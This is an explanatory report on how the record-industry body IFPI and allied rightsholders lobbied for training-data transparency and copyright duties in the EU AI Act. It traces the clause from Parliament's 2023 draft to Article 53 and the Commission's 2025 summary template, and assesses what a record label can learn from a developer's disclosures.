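# IFPI's lobbying for training-data transparency in the EU AI Act, 2023–2024

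## IFPI and the legal gap it wanted the AI Act to close

The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI) is the trade body for record companies worldwide. In 2023 and 2024 it lobbied European Union institutions over the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It wanted developers of generative AI, software that produces text, images or music on request, to disclose what they trained their models on and to respect EU copyright law. IFPI mostly acted in coalitions with publishers, film producers and authors' societies. The Act came into force in August 2024 with duties on both points.

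IFPI counts over 8,000 record companies as members, according to the note attached to its *EU AI Act trilogue agreement* (2023), and campaigns for "the rights of record producers". In law, a record producer is the company responsible for making a recording, not the studio producer. The songwriter or a music publisher holds the copyright in a song's melody and words, while the record company holds a separate "related right" in the recording. The international basis for this right goes back to a 1961 convention that protects "Producers of Phonograms" alongside performers and broadcasters. The European Parliament (2026) still cites the convention in a resolution of March 2026. A developer who copies a track into a training set therefore copies both the song and the recording, and the record company can object on its own account.

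### The exception and the opt-out

Whether it can object successfully depends on the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. Training a model involves copying: developers scrape files from the web, store them and process them. The directive treats much of this as text and data mining (TDM), which it defines as "any automated analytical technique" for generating information from digital text and data. For a commercial developer the rule in Article 4 works like this:

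1. Copying a recording normally requires permission from whoever holds the rights in it (the rightsholder).
2. Article 4 lifts that requirement if the developer has lawful access to the recording and copies it for text and data mining. Businesses can rely on this exception as freely as anyone else.
3. A rightsholder can opt out by expressly reserving its rights. For material on the public web it can do so in machine-readable form, for instance through metadata or a website's terms and conditions.
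4. After a valid opt-out the exception no longer covers the recording, and a developer who wants to copy it has to get a licence.

The burden thus falls on the record company. If it does nothing, the developer may copy.

A separate exception, in Article 3, lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research even if rightsholders have opted out, so it is important to know who did the copying. For example, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion apparently paid a German non-profit, LAION, to produce a training dataset. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a legal analysis from May 2023, concluded that Article 4 more likely than not governed at least part of that activity, though the answer was not obvious.

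Lawyers disagree about whether the exception covers generative AI. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, a policy brief written with support from Meta and Google, Quintais (2025) describes three views. Some scholars count every copy made in training as text and data mining, some exclude certain copies, and some hold that training a generative model falls outside the definition. If the last group is right, record companies never needed to opt out, because developers needed permission all along. But a record company that wanted to be safe in 2023 had to assume the exception applied and reserve its rights.

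### Why an opt-out was hard to enforce

Wolters Kluwer identified a clear shortcoming of Article 4: the opt-out depends heavily on training datasets being public, because rightsholders otherwise struggle to find out whether developers respect their reservations. Artists could use the website HaveIBeenTrained to withdraw their images from the public training set for a coming version of Stable Diffusion, and by late April 2023 the company behind the site reported more than a billion removals. OpenAI, by contrast, drew criticism for refusing to share details of the data behind its software, which left outsiders unable to check it for their own work.

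A record label may properly reserve the rights to its catalogue and then see a developer release a music generator. The developer may have ignored the reservation, copied the tracks before the reservation existed, found them on another site that carried no reservation, or never used them at all. These possibilities have quite different legal consequences, but the label cannot tell from outside which one occurred. To bring a court case, it needs some basis for alleging that copying took place. Licence negotiations also go badly when only the developer knows whether there is anything to license.

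Other rightsholders had the same complaint. In *Book publishers welcome the adoption of the AI Act*, the Federation of European Publishers (FEP) called generative AI a "black-box" to rightsholders and said that developers often obtained books without the owners' knowledge, some from illegal websites. In *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023), the law firm Freshfields summarized the creative industry's wider objections to the exception: the opt-out procedure was unclear, enforcement was doubtful, developers could get around an opt-out by taking the same material from another database, and the exception provided no fair remuneration.

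Transparency would help show whether a developer had honoured an opt-out, but it would not by itself get anyone paid. Commentators disagreed about who would gain from a working opt-out. According to Wolters Kluwer, Paul Keller thought it could strengthen rightsholders' bargaining power and lead to licensing deals. Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow expected large companies to use their market power to make artists sign away their "training rights" for reduced pay. Their argument is awkward for a record industry body, because a label's interest in licensing its recordings is not the same as a musician's interest in being paid for them.

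The directive that created the exception was the obvious place to repair it, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, had said it was "not planning to revise this directive", Freshfields reported. The AI Act was already going through the legislature.

### How the AI Act became law

Most EU laws start with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament, made up of directly elected members (MEPs), and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, have equal power to amend it. After each settles its own position, negotiators from both meet the Commission behind closed doors, in talks known as the trilogue, to agree a single text. Parliament and the Council then each vote on that text.

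The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a page tracking the law's progress, except for the date of Parliament's final vote, which comes from Morrison Foerster's *EU AI Act* (2024).

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
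| June to December 2023 | Trilogue meetings |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text, 523 to 46 with 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves the final text |
| 13 June and 12 July 2024 | Signature, then publication in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no copyright rules. Freshfields found this unsurprising, since the copyright exception was new and member states had until 2021 to put it into national law. The proposal sorted AI systems into risk categories, from minimal to unacceptable, and attached heavier duties to the riskier ones. The law blog TechnoLlama notes that the drafters did not originally intend it to deal with copyright. The Council's position of December 2022, adopted the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, added provisions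 on general-purpose AI, but Parliament's summary of the Council's main changes includes nothing on copyright.

This left Parliament, the one institution that had not yet settled its text.

### Eleven days in April 2023

Parliament's negotiators were not planning to deal with the subject either. In February 2023 Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two rapporteurs (the MEPs steering the law through Parliament), told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. Two months later he was proposing rules for it. Coulter and Mukherjee reconstructed the change for Reuters in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, using interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks.

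On 17 April Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, proposed that companies with generative AI systems disclose any copyrighted material used in training. Four people who attended the meetings told Reuters about the proposal and said it drew support across party lines. The political groups reached a deal on the whole law on 27 April.

Some MEPs had wanted more than transparency. Axel Voss, a German conservative who had been rapporteur for the 2019 Copyright Directive, proposed that companies should have to ask rightsholders for permission before using their data. The directive lets a developer copy until the rightsholder objects, whereas his proposal would have required consent first. His colleagues rejected it as too restrictive and a threat to a young industry. A separate Reuters story, *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* (Mukherjee and Foo, 2023), cited a single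 source for the claim that some committee members first wanted to ban the use of copyrighted material in training and later settled for transparency. That may be a second proposal or a blunter description of Voss's. The two stories appeared a day apart and share a reporter, but neither explains how the ideas relate.

Some MEPs favoured a new, separate law for general-purpose AI, according to Mangin's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*. Had they prevailed, rightsholders would probably have had to wait years for any disclosure duty. The disclosure clause gave record companies less than a right to be asked for permission, but it was part of a law that was close to the final negotiations.

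### What Parliament's clause required

The wording changed at least once that spring. A compromise draft that leaked before the committee vote would have required developers to publish only "a summary" of their use of copyright-protected training data. By 16 May, when Freshfields analysed the consolidated text, the summary had to be "sufficiently detailed". It is unclear from the press accounts who added those two words, which became the most contested in the clause.

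The two lead committees approved the draft on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Article 28b(4)(c) of Parliament's adopted text required providers of generative models to document and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of training data "protected under copyright law".

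The duty applied to developers of a "foundation model", the drafts' term for a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, if the model was used for generative AI. It also applied to companies that specialised a foundation model for generating content. Developers had to comply before putting the model on the market, even if they released it under an open-source licence. Under the May draft, a breach could bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, whichever was higher.

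For record companies, though, the clause had limits. It applied "without prejudice" to copyright legislation, so it did not change the rules on when training needs permission. Article 28b also contained no express duty to respect opt-outs. The clause required a summary of use rather than a list of works, although early headlines about disclosing "any copyrighted material" had suggested more. A developer might have argued that a line about "music from publicly accessible websites" was enough, and a label would have learned almost nothing from that.

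Wolters Kluwer considered a full, itemised list of protected works impossible because the threshold for copyright protection is low, no registration is required, ownership differs from country to country, and the data identifying owners is poor. It suggested giving rightsholders access to datasets so that they could exercise their opt-outs, or requiring only best efforts. Freshfields added that deciding whether an item is protected takes legal analysis and sometimes a lawsuit, and that developers have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets. These objections are strong against a complete list of every protected work on the web, but weaker against naming the main datasets and sources, which a developer could do without settling who owns each item.

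The phrase "protected under copyright law" was also imprecise for record companies, whose right in a recording is a related right rather than copyright. Lawyers often use "copyright" for both, so the wording may have made no difference in practice. The final Act's recital on text and data mining, which TechnoLlama quotes, refers to "copyright and related rights".

### Whether IFPI had a hand in it

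The press accounts of the April negotiations cited above and the Wolters Kluwer and Freshfields analyses credit the proposal to Tudorache and Benifei, and none of them names IFPI. As examples of outside calls for transparency, Wolters Kluwer cites a joint appeal by authors and performers and a recommendation from Communia, a group that defended the opt-out as a fair balance between rightsholders and AI developers. Support for disclosure therefore extended beyond those who wanted to restrict training. On the day of the committee vote, GESAC, the European umbrella group for authors' societies, welcomed the result in *AI Act* (2023) while asking for a "clear and effective obligation" in the final law.

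The press reports don't rule out a role for IFPI. The reporters' sources described what MEPs proposed to one another, and they could easily have left out a lobbyist's email or meeting a month earlier. MEPs' published meeting lists and the EU's lobby register are more likely to show such contact. Based on the press reports alone, the clause was the rapporteurs' idea, and Parliament had already adopted it when IFPI and its allies issued their joint statement in July 2023.

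## What IFPI and its allies demanded, and how they pressed for it

On 19 July 2023, five weeks after Parliament adopted its position, IFPI and eleven other trade bodies issued a joint statement, *European creators and right holders call for meaningful transparency obligations on AI* (2023). They backed Parliament's clause as "a first step in the right direction" but asked for considerably more. Parliament wanted developers to publish a summary of their use of protected material, but the signatories described the clause as a much stricter duty to record training data and disclose it in enough detail for rightsholders "to identify and enforce their rights".

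### The demands, and their use in a dispute

The signatories wanted developers to train only on lawfully accessed content, "including by appropriate prior authorisations". The word "including" left room for lawful routes other than permission, and Article 4 already provided one through its text and data mining exception. The signatories did not mention the exception or the opt-out, and called only for compliance with "the existing EU copyright framework". If the exception covers generative AI, this demand would have given almost nothing new to a label that suspected a developer of training a music generator on its catalogue but could not prove it. The industry held that training requires a licence, but the music trade news site CMU noted the next day, in *Music industry organisations call on EU institutions to back transparency obligations* (2023), that not all AI companies agreed.

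The demand that developers clearly identify their content and sources would have helped more, because a label could have used that information to find out whether it had a case at all. Knowing the sources as well as the titles also matters because, if the developer took the tracks from a pirate site, the label could argue that the developer never had lawful access to them. Without lawful access, the exception fails whether or not the label had opted out.

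The signatories also wanted detailed records, open to rightsholders, of the works used and "the basis on which they were accessed". The record of that basis would probably be more useful in court, since it would show what the developer had relied on, such as the exception or a licence from someone else. The records would also cover "other protected subject matter", which includes recordings more clearly than the word "copyright" in Parliament's clause.

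This duty would fall on deployers, the businesses that put an AI system to use, as well as on developers. A label might find it easier to pursue a European video app than the foreign company whose music model the app runs on. But the app's operator would know only what the developer had passed on, so this part of the demand depends on the developer keeping good records. The signatories did not say how a rightsholder would get access. They could have emphasized more that inspection on request would expose fewer trade secrets than publication.

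IFPI and its allies wanted developers to keep records from the start of development, giving "a full chain of use". Developers often build on datasets that someone else compiled, as Stable Diffusion's developers did with LAION's, and may filter or discard files long before the final training run. With records from those early stages, a label could establish who copied a track and when, and therefore whether its opt-out was already in place.

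The signatories used the term "AI laundering" for training a model where the copyright rules suit the developer and then selling it in Europe. This is possible because copyright is territorial, so copying on an American server is normally a matter for American law. The coalition wanted the record-keeping duty to cover every system that was available in the EU or whose output people used there, wherever the training or testing took place. A record label would then get evidence about a model trained in California. That evidence alone would not make the copying unlawful in Europe, but the label could use it in an American lawsuit or in licence talks.

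The final demand was that a failure to keep detailed records create "a presumption of use". A developer without such records would have to prove that it hadn't copied a label's recordings, whereas ordinarily the label has to prove the copying. There is a good argument for this, because without some such penalty a developer with no records is safer in court than one with careful records. The weakness is that a developer that lost its files might face the presumption from every rightsholder who came forward, including many whose work it had never used. The presumption would also establish only use, so the developer could still argue that Article 4 permitted it.

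Disclosure was intended partly to support litigation, though a label with good evidence may never need to sue. As CMU explained, disclosure could also help with future licensing models.

### A coalition wider than music

| Sector | Signatories of the July 2023 statement |
|---|---|
| Record companies | IFPI; IMPALA (independent music companies) |
| Music publishers | ICMP; IMPF (independent publishers) |
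| Authors' societies | GESAC |
| Book and academic publishers | FEP; STM |
| Newspapers and magazines | ENPA; EMMA; EPC (heads of large media groups) |
| Film and television producers | CEPI |
| Picture agencies | CEPIC |

These allies strengthened IFPI's case. The music signatories represented rights in both songs and recordings, so lawmakers heard the same request from both groups whose licences a developer would need. GESAC brought in authors' societies with over a million members and other rightsholders. The press bodies brought in newspaper owners, and MEPs facing an election in June 2024 had some reason to listen to them. This wider support also made the request harder to dismiss as the record industry's usual complaint about new technology.

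The coalition wrote of protecting "the livelihoods of European creators", but most of its members represent companies, and no musicians' or performers' union signed the common text. The text also left out matters that concern music in particular, such as cloned voices.

Some signatories of the July statement soon met Commission officials responsible for AI and copyright, according to *Ensuring Transparency and Ethical AI* (October 2023), an account by the picture agencies' association CEPIC. The officials asked how detailed disclosure should be, whether strict rules would harm the EU's competitiveness, and how the Copyright Directive worked in practice. On detail, the rightsholders pointed to existing standards such as IPTC's, which news and picture agencies use to label their material. This is a reasonable answer for photographs, but less clearly so for a dataset of recordings. CEPIC lists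 music among the sectors present but does not name IFPI.

On 8 November rightsholders made their case at an early-morning meeting in Parliament on the transparency duties. Geoff Taylor, who led AI at Sony Music, spoke alongside people from the media group Schibsted and the Danish Rights Alliance, and the programme included an explanation of why disclosure was "technically feasible". CEPIC's *Meeting with Key Negotiators and Experts of the European Parliament* (2023) lists Tudorache, one of the two rapporteurs, and Voss, who had wanted a consent rule, as confirmed attendees. IFPI is again not named, but a major record company was able to address one of Parliament's chief negotiators a month before the deal.

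### November 2023: a code of conduct instead of law

Ten days later, on 18 November, France, Germany and Italy put the whole chapter on foundation models in danger by circulating a joint paper that asked for a code of conduct in place of binding rules. According to *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, the three governments wanted companies to publish data sheets covering their models, bias studies and intended uses. Sanctions would come only after repeated breaches of the code. The governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI, not in the underlying technology.

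They did not want to hold back European start-ups such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, as Bertuzzi (2024) later reported for the news site Euractiv. Agence Europe's account of the paper contains nothing about copyright, but the copyright duties were attached to foundation models and would probably have been dropped along with the other duties on those models. A contributor to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright* made this connection at the time. The dispute over industrial policy had become the main threat to the clause that IFPI and its allies wanted.

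Technology companies opposed the clause directly. *Byte by byte*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes their objections, drawing on papers obtained from the Swedish government through freedom-of-information requests. Microsoft called copyright disclosure "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta said the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". Meta also sent governments a 134-page table of suggested wording, in the four-column layout that the trilogue negotiators used.

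On 27 November six associations (BSA, CCIA, Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco and ITI) made a similar case in public. They called the copyright rules "out of place in the AI Act", a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and complained that nobody had assessed the impact of such late additions. The procedural complaint had some merit, since the Commission's 2021 proposal contained no copyright rules to assess. Their other argument, that the existing opt-out could already deal with the problem, was much weaker because the opt-out was hard to enforce without disclosure.

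Authors and performers had issued their own appeal four days earlier. The groups behind it included journalists, literary translators, scriptwriters and songwriters, according to Mangin's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*. They wanted "the highest level of transparency" about training data, proof from deployers that training had been lawful, and labels on AI-generated content. The text in CIAM's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* shows that they also asked lawmakers not to mention the Article 4 opt-out mechanism in the Act, arguing that it had yet to prove its "legitimacy and effectiveness". The July coalition had not made this request, and the Council presidency's latest draft referred to the opt-out. The creators presumably feared that a duty to respect opt-outs would confirm that developers may train on everything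 else.

IFPI does not appear to have signed this appeal. CMU's *Creator groups call for EU AI Act to retain strong transparency obligations* (2023) attributes it to groups representing individual creators, but notes that labels and publishers agreed about transparency. IFPI contributed a survey that month. *Music fans worldwide believe human creativity essential in time of AI* (2023), published on the same day as the technology associations' statement, reported that 76% of fans thought AI should not use or ingest an artist's music or vocals without permission. This was useful publicity for a consent rule, but the negotiators were not discussing consent.

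Other music bodies were more visible than IFPI in the last days before the December trilogue. CMU's *CISAC President Björn Ulvaeus calls on EU to keep clear transparency obligations* (2023) reports that CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, wrote to lawmakers on 1 December. On 4 December IMPALA called for duties to respect copyright and keep detailed records. IFPI's news archive has no joint appeal in the two weeks between the survey and its welcome for the trilogue agreement on 10 December, and the public evidence from that period contains little from IFPI itself. IFPI may have been working through its members, through IMPALA's and GESAC's efforts, or in private.

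### The week before the ambassadors' vote

The December agreement kept binding rules for general-purpose models, but the member states still had to approve it. COREPER, the committee of their ambassadors to the EU, made the decision on 2 February 2024. Briganti (2024) wrote afterwards in *EU countries reach agreement on AI* that approval was "by no means a foregone conclusion".

The digital-policy group Open Future reported in *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) that France led the resistance and still had two objections to the rules on these models. France considered the copyright transparency provision too broad, and it thought the threshold for classing a model as a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, was too low. Germany also wanted lighter rules on powerful models, though press accounts of its position do not single out copyright.

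German rightsholders also lobbied their own government. On 26 January the Copyright Initiative, an alliance of 44 associations of authors and performers, joined press, publishing, film and music bodies in sending an open letter to Chancellor Olaf Scholz and four ministers. They asked the government to approve the draft "without further restrictions" and called the compromise "the absolute minimum level of protection". IFPI did not sign the letter, but the German Music Industry Association (BVMI), which IFPI calls its "National Group in Germany", did.

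Four days later Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister and one of the letter's addressees, announced that his government would support the Act. According to Bertuzzi, Wissing, a liberal, was isolated from his coalition partners and had to give up his reservations. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* cites a German press report that he had reached a compromise. Neither account mentions the letter, though it may have strengthened the position of ministers who already disagreed with him.

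IFPI's own letter came on 1 February, the day before the vote. In *EU AI Act Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024), a coalition claiming more than two hundred organisations urged member states to approve the deal. The signatories now stressed how little the text required, calling its duties "light-touch obligations" and "a minimum basis" for making sure developers respected rights and sought authorisation. They no longer made the July demands for a presumption of use and for records going back to the start of development. They said licensing would bring partnerships and innovation, and that the EU could set a global standard.

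It made sense for the coalition to defend a clause that it considered too modest, because any government that reopened the text could also weaken it. In November the creators' groups had used "light touch" to criticize self-regulation, but by February the coalition was using the phrase to promote the rules to governments that thought them too heavy. The letter came late, when Germany had already changed its position and France was losing allies.

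The ambassadors approved the Act unanimously. According to Bertuzzi, France had few options left. The operative articles were closed to changes, and Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency in January, offered governments a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice and refused to delay the vote. Once Germany had decided in favour, France could not assemble enough opposition. The French government was also divided, with the economy ministry disliking the deal and the culture ministry wanting to protect rightsholders. The culture ministry was a natural ally for IFPI inside the most reluctant government, though Bertuzzi does not report any contact between them.

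According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France obtained regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts and officials read a law. It also secured an assurance that later Commission rules would take business secrecy into account. Open Future is right that France "backed down" on the articles, but on copyright, the argument about trade secrets would continue when the Commission decided how much detail a summary needed.

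IFPI then urged Parliament, which had yet to vote, to approve the law "without delay", according to CMU's *Music industry welcomes EU member states agreeing AI Act* (2024).

### Lobbying registers and closed talks

IFPI is listed in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby EU institutions can declare their budgets and aims. MP of the Week, a site that compiles MEPs' declared meetings, links IFPI's register entry to an event with Voss on copyright and generative AI in September 2025. The event took place more than a year after the Act became law, so it is not evidence of contact during the negotiations.

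In 2023 Universal Music declared €200,000 to €299,999 in lobbying costs on the register, according to LobbyFacts' *Universal Music Group NV*, and named the AI Act among its main targets. GESAC, another music lobbyist, declared €600,000 to €699,999, according to LobbyFacts' *Groupement Européen des Sociétés d'Auteurs et Compositeurs* (2024). These sums cover all their EU lobbying, and neither indicates IFPI's budget. Corporate Europe Observatory put the technology sector's annual total at €113 million. Record companies also lobby through several bodies, so no single register entry would cover all their lobbying.

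Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs had declared in 2023, of which 185 were with "industry and trade associations". For senior Commission officials, the figure was 84 of 97. Its press release reported these as 66% and 86% of meetings with "corporate interest". IFPI is a trade association, so any meeting with it would count towards that share. The percentages therefore compare business with civil society and academics, and do not show whether technology companies had more access than record companies.

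The group's more specific findings are better evidence on that point. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most meetings with MEPs, and Google had ten with commissioners and their staff. But the researchers collected the data on MEPs on 12 October 2023, before the rightsholders' November meeting in Parliament and before the French, German and Italian paper. Also, 225 of the 277 meetings took place before Parliament's June vote. The count is therefore little evidence of lobbying in the months when the copyright clause was most at risk.

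The public record is incomplete because the negotiators met behind closed doors and much of the paperwork was never released. Outsiders can file freedom-of-information requests about the Commission's meetings, but Corporate Europe Observatory notes that they cannot do so for individual MEPs. Some lobbyists knew far more than the public did. On 13 October, Microsoft sent governments a position paper that reflected a new plan for tiers of foundation models, four days before the press reported the plan.

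The Swedish documents show which words Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted to change. Corporate Europe Observatory was investigating technology companies, and its report describes no comparable papers from rightsholders. IFPI may have sent governments its own amendments, or left the drafting to GESAC or a member company. It is also unknown whether any negotiator proposed the presumption of use, or whether IFPI dropped it in private well before it was publicly dropped in the February letter.

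## What Article 53 requires, and which demands it met

Article 53 of the AI Act places two copyright duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The summary requirement comes from the clause that Parliament adopted in June 2023. The policy requirement was added that autumn, when Spain held the Council presidency and drafted the compromises.

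### From Parliament's clause to the final text

Parliament's text required a summary only of training data "protected under copyright law". In November 2023 Communia called that limit arbitrary and possibly unworkable. By then the Spanish presidency had replaced it with a draft requiring a summary of all training content. This duty was wider but easier to carry out, because developers no longer had to work out which of their files were under copyright. The change also made clear that the summary had to cover recordings.

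The presidency also wanted developers to show that they had taken adequate measures to honour opt-outs, and to publish information about how they managed copyright. Article 53(1)(c) met these demands only in part, because it requires providers to have a copyright policy but not to publish it.

A compromise text that Politico published on 6 December, just before the political deal, described the policy as one "to respect Union copyright law". The Official Journal version requires compliance with Union law "on copyright and related rights". The added words removed doubt about whether the policy covered related rights, which film producers and press publishers hold as well as record companies. It is unclear who asked for the change.

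Article 53(1)(d) kept Parliament's phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" and added that providers must follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models. The negotiators therefore left open how detailed the required summary had to be.

Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by naming the main datasets and describing other sources in narrative form. In the final version, the summary is also meant to help copyright holders and others "to exercise and enforce their rights", a purpose missing from the passage as commentators quoted it in December. This is close to the July coalition's request for enough detail "to identify and enforce their rights", though identification is the harder part. The recital also protects trade secrets and confidential business information,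 presumably the mention of business secrecy that France obtained.

### The case against listing every work

Organisations that favoured transparency had argued against an itemised list. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), published the day before the October trilogue, said that developers should not have to "literally list out every item", because this would be impractical and unnecessary for checking opt-outs. It also called for lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source projects, because heavy ones might leave AI development to a few large firms.

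Communia proposed that developers instead publish the websites and other sources they had copied from, along with the machine-readable opt-out methods they had obeyed. Rightsholders could then see whether a developer had used a pirate site or ignored a common opt-out signal, without anyone having to identify billions of items.

The argument about scale is convincing, but the claim that item-level detail adds nothing when checking opt-outs is less convincing, at least for music. A label's recordings sit on streaming services and video platforms it doesn't control, beside millions of recordings owned by others. If a developer names one of those platforms, the label still doesn't know whether its own recordings were among the files. An itemised list could settle that, provided the developer could recognise the recordings.

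After the December deal, Communia said the negotiators had struck "a good balance". But it also wanted conditional access to non-public training datasets through a data trust, an intermediary that would let people confirm legal compliance. The Act includes neither this nor the July coalition's similar demand for records that rightsholders could inspect.

Paul Keller, who co-founded Open Future, was similarly positive in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts*. He thought the recital had largely addressed fears that the summary would be too burdensome for developers. He wrote that a narrative report on data sources was already common practice for open-source models, and that the duty was clearly aimed at large commercial developers who had been reluctant to describe their data. He expected even high-level descriptions to show outsiders whether a developer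 had used lawfully accessible sources.

Keller considered the copyright policy more significant than the summary. He argued that by referring to Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, lawmakers had accepted that the text and data mining exception covers AI training, which "should put an end to this discussion". The creators' groups had asked lawmakers in November not to mention Article 4, and his reading suggests they had good reason to worry. Record companies gained a requirement that developers honour opt-outs, but the same provision gave developers a strong argument that they may copy any work whose rightsholder has not opted out.

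### How the copyright policy works

The policy must enable a provider to "identify and comply with" opt-outs, including through "state-of-the-art technologies", which the Act does not specify. Signatories to the Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to obeying robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit, and other widely used machine-readable signals. They also commit not to circumvent technical protections such as paywalls, and to keep their crawlers away from sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers. They must also give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

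This works best for a label's own website. The label cannot edit a video platform's robots.txt file, and the opt-out does not carry over when someone uploads its track elsewhere. Keller expected the policy to help only if a generally accepted standard for opt-outs emerged. In October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* still said that there was no agreed standard and that developers did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt.

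The AI Office checks whether a provider has met the duty, but recital 108 rules out a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. A record label that thinks a developer copied a particular album must therefore still bring its own claim under copyright law.

Providers of open-source models still have both copyright duties because, according to Recital 104, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what it was trained on. They can be exempt from the separate duties to write technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

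Article 53 less clearly covers a dedicated music generator. It applies to general-purpose models, which must be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a rough test based on computing power and on whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Music is not in that test. A large chatbot that also composes songs would normally qualify, but the developer of a model that only makes music could argue that it need not publish a summary. Parliament's clause would have left less room for this argument, since it covered companies that specialised a foundation model for generating content.

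### What goes into the template

The Commission published the template in July 2025. It has three parts.

1. **The model and its data.** The provider names itself and the model, and states which kinds of content it used (text, images, audio, video), roughly how much of each, and when it last collected data.
2. **Sources.** The provider names the large public datasets it used and describes the smaller ones. For its own web scraping, it names its crawlers, gives the collection period and lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider also reports its use of licensed data, other private datasets, user data and AI-generated data.
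3. **Processing.** The provider describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Because of trade secrets, providers disclose the most about public datasets and scraped websites, and much less about private deals. A developer that licensed recordings from a record company has to disclose that it used licensed audio, but not the licensor or the price. The form still restores part of the Spanish presidency's proposal, because the provider must publicly explain its opt-out measures even though it may keep the policy itself private.

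The template includes lists of domains and questions about opt-outs, which makes it look more like Communia's proposal of November 2023 than the July coalition's. The resemblance does not show that the Commission borrowed from Communia, because Recital 107 already suggested a similar approach, and Wolters Kluwer and Freshfields had raised similar objections to full lists.

### What a label could learn about its recordings

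Suppose a small label has 3,000 recordings. It has opted out on its own website, which offers short previews, and it distributes full tracks through streaming services and a video platform. A developer releases a general-purpose model that can generate music and completes the template correctly.

The label learns from the summary that the developer trained on audio and when it collected the data. If the summary names a public music dataset, the label can download it and search for its own tracks. This is the best case, because a match is evidence about particular recordings. The collection dates may also help the label work out whether it opted out before the data was collected.

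The list of domains is harder to use. The label's own site is tiny and will almost certainly fall outside the top 10%, so its absence from the list does not mean that the developer copied nothing from it. If the video platform is on the list, the developer copied something from there, but perhaps not the label's music. A pirate music site on the list would be far more useful, as evidence that the developer lacked lawful access.

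As Keller expected, outsiders can therefore check lawful access when the source is obviously illegal. It is doubtful that they can when the source is a legitimate platform, because the answer may depend on whether the developer bypassed the platform's technical protection to get the files, and a template entry naming the platform will not show that.

The label learns even less from disclosures about private data. A general description of a "licensed audio collection" does not show whether a distributor licensed the label's catalogue without authority. The form also has no field for recordings that the developer obtained and then discarded. Even an accurate summary may therefore leave the label unable to tell whether the developer copied any of its tracks.

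### Dates and fines

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Both duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

A provider must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the market. If it trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. For older models, a provider may leave gaps where the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to recover, but must state and justify them. Some of the models that prompted the campaign may therefore have the least complete summaries.

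The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Both figures are higher than those in Parliament's draft. Rightsholders receive none of this money and would need a separate copyright claim to recover damages.

### The demands of July 2023 against the final law

| Demand | Official Journal text and template | Outcome |
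|---|---|---|
| Training only on lawfully accessed content | Policy to comply with existing copyright law; no new consent rule | Partly met |
| Identification of content and sources | Main datasets and domains, but not individual works | Partly met |
| Coverage of recordings and other protected subject matter | Summary covers all content; policy covers related rights | Met |
| Detailed records open to rightsholders | Technical documentation available only to authorities, on request | Not met |
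| Records from the start of development | No duty to record who copied a work or when | Not met |
| The same duties for deployers | Article 53 binds only providers | Not met |
| Duties wherever training takes place | Summary required; policy extended by a recital | Partly met |
| Presumption of use if records are missing | No such rule | Not met |

Article 53 requires providers to record much of the information that labels wanted. The technical documentation must cover where training data came from and how the provider obtained and selected it. However, the Act gives access only to the authorities, not to labels, and most open-source providers are exempt from preparing the documentation.

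Without a presumption of use, a label that sues a developer still has to prove copying, even if the developer's records are poor enough to risk a fine. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, counts such a presumption among the major barriers that the EU's opt-out system avoids.

### Models trained outside the EU

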